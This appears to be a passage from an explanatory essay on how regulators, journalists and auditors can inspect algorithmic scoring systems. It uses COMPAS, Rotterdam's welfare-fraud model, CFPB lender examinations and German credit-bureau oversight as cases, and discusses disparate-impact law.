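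A lender could provide both by giving the evidence behind the rule it applied. The invented lender, using its small decision tree and 10% threshold, would refuse someone who uses 30% of her limit and moved in recently. It could tell her that the tree put her in a group of 25 past borrowers, of whom 4 (16%) defaulted. With so few people, the group's true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. She or an adviser could then object that the lender doesn't know whether her group's risk is above the threshold, an argument she couldn't have drawn from "length of residence" or "you would have been accepted after 12 months at your address".

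## What regulators and auditors can inspect

An applicant sees only what the lender sends her. A regulator can compare thousands of decisions, and an auditor may be able to run the model. How much they can establish depends mostly on the access they get:

| Access | What an inspector can establish | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores or decisions, with later outcomes | Whether results and mistakes differ between groups | Which features produced the difference |
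| Ability to submit test cases | How the score responds to each change tried | What happens in cases nobody tried |
| Model file | Every feature, and the score for any case | Why the learner found these patterns, and whether they are sound |
| Training data and development records | Who is missing, what the label means, which alternatives people rejected | Outcomes nobody recorded, such as those of refused applicants |

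### Scores without a formula

COMPAS, the American risk score for defendants, is an example of the lowest level of access. Its developer, Northpointe, said its calculations were proprietary and declined to share them, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica therefore worked from results. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. Their main results for Black and White defendants were:

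| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years, according to the records | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated medium or high risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because of the second and third rows. Northpointe defended it with the kind of comparison in the last row, where a medium or high rating means much the same for both groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because the rows are connected:

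share wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)/a × c

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend, a is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. Suppose a and c were both 60% in each group. The score would wrongly flag 42% of the people who did not reoffend in a group where p is 51%, compared with 26% in a group where p is 39%. An imperfect score can't equalize a, c and the rate of wrongful flags when the groups' recorded reoffending differs. This arithmetic doesn't show that the score is fair, since differences in policing may account for part of the gap between 51% and 39%.

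Even the first row depends on how the journalists assembled their data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), their records of new offences stopped at the end of March 2016, so they could not follow people scored after March 2014 for two full years. Of these people, they kept those who had reoffended but left out those who had not, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The omission hardly affects the second row, which covers only people who did not reoffend, but it makes the last row look better than it should.

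Establishing what the score is based on proved harder. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of the same sex and age band with similar records. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that such a result is unreliable if the regression has the wrong form for age. If Black defendants are younger on average and the regression understates how much youth raises the score, it will attribute some of the effect of age to race. Rudin et al. say ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression used three age bands instead, but one ran from 25 to 45, so the objection still has some force.

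Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the part of the score that depends on age. Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several scales for things such as criminal history and education. Someone with no criminal history and the lowest possible value on every scale should have a score that reflects only age, so the team looked for the lowest score at each age. If the documentation were right, these scores would lie on a straight line. Instead they fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year from then until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

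After subtracting this curve, the team concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. The curve is based on about 100 people and assumes that they had the lowest values on scales the researchers couldn't see. The researchers had none of the 12 questionnaire items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. They acknowledge that only the company could verify their hypotheses.

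The two sides disagree about how many facts the COMPAS score uses. Rudin and colleagues give 137, the number of items Northpointe collects. In 2018 the company, by then called Equivant, said that its risk model used only six inputs and that most of the items served other purposes. Rudin and colleagues describe COMPAS as a product of years of theoretical and empirical research, so the difficulty of inspecting it can't be blamed on machine learning. If the model uses only six inputs, publishing a one- or two-page description of it would probably have settled most of this dispute.

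### Submitting test cases

An auditor who can submit test applications learns more. If the invented lender returns exact probabilities, the auditor can work out its whole logistic regression from four applications. One with every feature at zero gives the starting value of −2.5, and three more, each with a different feature raised, give the weights. If the lender returns only yes or no, the auditor can still find a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range. Seven applications would show, to within one percentage point, how much of her credit limit a particular applicant could use before the lender refused her.

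This works well because the auditor knows what kind of formula she is looking for. But a model with 20 yes-or-no features and unknown interactions has 1,048,576 possible cases, and a rule that affects only one rare combination may never come up.

The test cases can also miss unequal outcomes. The lender that accepted everyone in the north and refused everyone in the south would pass a test using pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's ethnic group. The model doesn't receive the group, so both applications in each pair would get the same answer, even though the two groups' approval rates are very unequal. To find the problem, the auditor has to vary location as well, and then compare the results with where the two groups live.

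Outsiders often can't submit applications from invented people, because a lender will look for a matching credit file. A regulator can require the lender to run altered copies of real applications, but it must also check that the lender runs them through the model used for real decisions. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and lowered emissions while it ran.

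### The model file in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the rules. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for material on such systems. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to hand over its model file.

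The file contained a gradient-boosted model with 315 features and 500 trees, each with up to nine questions. The features included age, sex, number of children, length of the last relationship and about 20 measures of language. Another 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, according to WIRED's account of the joint investigation, republished in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model didn't use ethnicity directly. Nobody could read the whole rule, but the journalists could run the model as often as they liked.

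The journalists counted the highest-scoring 10% of people in the training data as high-risk and ran two tests. First they compared real groups, such as parents and everyone else. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. Then they made copies of the data, each with only one feature changed for everyone. When they set everyone's number of children to one, the share of people above the high-risk threshold was only 1.09 times the usual 10%. Most of the difference between parents and others therefore came from other features associated with having children.

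In the first test, women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but in the second, changing only the recorded sex made a difference of almost 0.02. Other features must have partly offset the effect among real women. In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Recording everyone's Dutch as poor instead of good made them 2.2 times as likely to be flagged, which matters because language can be a proxy for ethnicity.

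The journalists also changed several features together. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was at position 16,815 on the city's list, where people above position 27,000 could be investigated. Changing the man to a woman added 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent break-up after a long relationship, and trouble paying bills raised the position to 28,717. The order of the changes affects the size of each step but not the final position.

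These tests show what the model does with a given record, which nobody managed for COMPAS, but not whether the people it flagged were more likely to have broken the rules. The city refused to release the outcomes of its past investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not compare error rates between groups, as ProPublica had for COMPAS. Changing one feature at a time can also produce rare combinations, such as someone over 60 with a very young child, and the model's scores for them may mean little.

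### Training data and development records

Rotterdam refused to give the journalists the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each feature instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally included the actual records, without names. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) notes that most municipalities are even less forthcoming.

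The records revealed faults that the model file could not. They covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated, of whom only 52 were under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important feature, and youth raised the score. Someone with only the model file would see that young people get high scores, and might reasonably assume that the city had plenty of evidence for this.

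The data also show that the inputs left out a lot of information. For certain fields, the system stored a 1 if a caseworker had written any comment and a 0 if not. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore counted the same as a note praising that desire. About half the people had a language code of 0, and the city could not say what that code meant.

Documents about a system's development can reveal problems in its training data. The training label combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, such as reporting a change of address late. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample, because the city had picked many of them after tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups. If tips turn up more violations than campaigns do, and more of the tips are about women, a model trained on this data will associate being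 a woman with breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports could show that this was likely but not that it had happened, because the city wouldn't say who had been selected and how.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom the journalists consulted, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure refers to the share of checks that found violations. Investigators would then have found violations in about 32% of the cases the model flagged, compared with 21% of randomly selected cases. That would help investigators, but about two-thirds of the people flagged would still have done nothing wrong.

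The source code contained a test for whether the model flagged some groups more often. The city told the journalists that it had never run that script, though it had run similar tests and found differences. It changed the feature selection four times before suspending the model in 2021. An inspector with only the final file would not know about those changes, or that the city had known of the problem.

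### What supervisors report

Financial supervisors can demand most of this material, so secrecy should be less of an obstacle for them. The CFPB's January 2025 *Supervisory Highlights* describes what its examiners found at American credit-card and car lenders. Some car lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, many of them unrelated to a traditional credit file. Examiners said this made it difficult to monitor whether any input, alone or in combination, acted as a proxy for a characteristic such as race. A thousand inputs can be combined into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

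The lenders had made this harder for themselves. They had no adequate process for reviewing inputs before use, and they kept any input that seemed to add accuracy without measuring how much. Their own analysis had identified some of these inputs as among the most predictive of a protected characteristic. They had also not checked whether their method of selecting reasons for refusal letters was accurate. That is a serious failing because explanation methods easily disagree, and the lenders could have tested theirs without understanding every tree.

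At the credit-card lenders, examiners found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for White ones, and traced part of the gap to the scoring models. They used freely available software to build alternatives with the same type of learner. For most of the models they examined, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparity meaningfully while predicting about as well. The bureau names no lenders and gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvements were. But the examiners got useful results from models they may not have been able to explain, because they had the data and could train new ones.

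American bank supervisors' guidance on model risk, introduced in 2011, relies heavily on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed people who are independent enough to object. It doesn't specify how much of a model those people must be able to explain. In *Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate or unstable, so a bank that supplies such an explanation may not have shown that it understands its model. They suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks properly. This is reasonable if supervisors can check the claimed improvement themselves, but otherwise they would be accepting the bank's own figures in place of an explanation.

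The petitions committee of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, recorded the argument that disclosing a credit bureau's formula to the supervisory authority is more effective than disclosing it publicly, because the authority has the expertise to check it. But *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* (Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner, 2018) listed supervisors' lack of staff and technical equipment among the core problems of scoring.

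In April 2026, members of parliament from the right-wing party AfD asked what the German government knew about the criteria and weights behind credit scores (Peterka, Meyer-Soltau and colleagues (2026), in *Transparenz, Nachvollziehbarkeit und Kontrolle von Bonitätsscores durch Auskunfteien*). In May, the government answered related questions from another party, Die Linke (Bundesregierung (2026), in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher*). It said it had no information on how many wrong or unlawful entries credit bureaus hold, and only public information on whether they store data they don't need. It referred both matters to the data protection authorities of the German states, which supervise the bureaus independently.

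These answers concern the data, not the weights, and the state authorities may know much more than the federal ministry. The weights of SCHUFA, the largest bureau, have been public since March 2026. But even a clear points table gives a wrong score if the data entered is wrong, and the federal government could not say how often that happens. It also pointed to a law parliament passed in April 2026, which regulates what kinds of data may go into a score and what bureaus must disclose.

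### Comparing results across groups

Inspectors can do some of their work without knowing how the model works. Outcome testing compares results such as approval rates, interest rates or error rates across groups. It works equally well for a points table, a neural network or a loan officer, which makes it attractive when a model is too complicated to read. It can also reveal a problem that nobody would have thought to look for in the features.

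A common test for whether a lender held one group to a stricter standard is to compare default rates among accepted borrowers, but these rates can differ even when the standard is the same. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with a default risk below 20%. In group A, 50 accepted borrowers have a risk of 5% and 50 have a risk of 18%. In group B, 90 have a risk of 5% and 10 have a risk of 18%. About 11.5% of the first group and 6.3% of the second will default, so an inspector could wrongly conclude that the lender held group B to a stricter standard. To avoid this error, the inspector has to compare people close to the threshold, which requires their scores as well as their outcomes.

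American regulators long treated a difference in results as a possible violation, whatever the lender intended. This doctrine, called disparate impact, also underlies the search for less discriminatory models. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, dropped disparate impact from its examinations in July. In November the CFPB proposed to remove the doctrine from Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise it. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its own disparate-impact regulations.

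Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims after these changes, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them, and only the Court or Congress can change that. Lenders can also face claims under state law. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included its use of an automated underwriting model. The state said one of the model's variables, the average default rate at the applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.

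Deliberate discrimination also remains illegal under federal law, including through a proxy chosen for that purpose, but it is much harder to prove from the outside than disparate impact. A difference in approval rates was enough to start a disparate-impact case. Proving intent requires finding out why the developers kept a feature, and only the development records are likely to show that. Dropping disparate impact therefore makes differences in outcomes, the easiest evidence to get, much less useful on their own. It also weakens lenders' legal reason to search for a less discriminatory model, though they may still want one.

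### Examining models and examining people

People who make decisions are hard to inspect too. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically White names got about 50% more replies than those with typically Black names. The experiment showed discrimination across many employers, but not whether a particular recruiter would have called a particular applicant if the applicant's name had been different, which even the recruiter may not know.

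Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in 2018 that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect because an inspector can run a model on an applicant's record, change one fact and run it again. A person tested this way might remember the first answer, get tired or try to make a good impression. The inspector can also examine the choices people made in building the model, such as the label and the candidate features. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics often hold algorithms to a standard of transparency that human decision-makers don't meet. For example, a judge's stated reasons can leave out influences she is unaware of.

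The Rotterdam case partly supports the argument. The journalists learned exactly how a change of sex affected thousands of scores, which they could not have learned by interviewing caseworkers. But they needed a city willing to release its model, and they were turned away almost everywhere else. Kleinberg and his colleagues acknowledge that the advantage depends on rules that make organisations keep their data and models and open them to inspection.

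The inspector also needs to know which group people belong to, but American lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. Leaving race out of the records helps prevent lenders from using it directly against applicants, but it also makes it harder to detect when a scoring system discriminates through other variables.

The model has to stay fixed as well. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70% of the features in the 2017–2018 version were still in the version the journalists tested, so their results may not apply to someone investigated in 2018. To account for an old decision, a lender has to save the exact version of the model, the applicant's data from that day and the threshold then in force. A lender using TabPFN would also have to save the table of past borrowers, because that table is part of the rule.

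Rerunning the model lets an inspector check only the part of a decision that the model made. When a Rotterdam recipient's score was high enough, the city's investigators decided whether to check her bank statements or visit her home, and what counted as a violation once they got there. To examine those decisions, an inspector has to compare how staff treated people with similar scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with doctors. This involves the same difficulties as examining any other human judgement.
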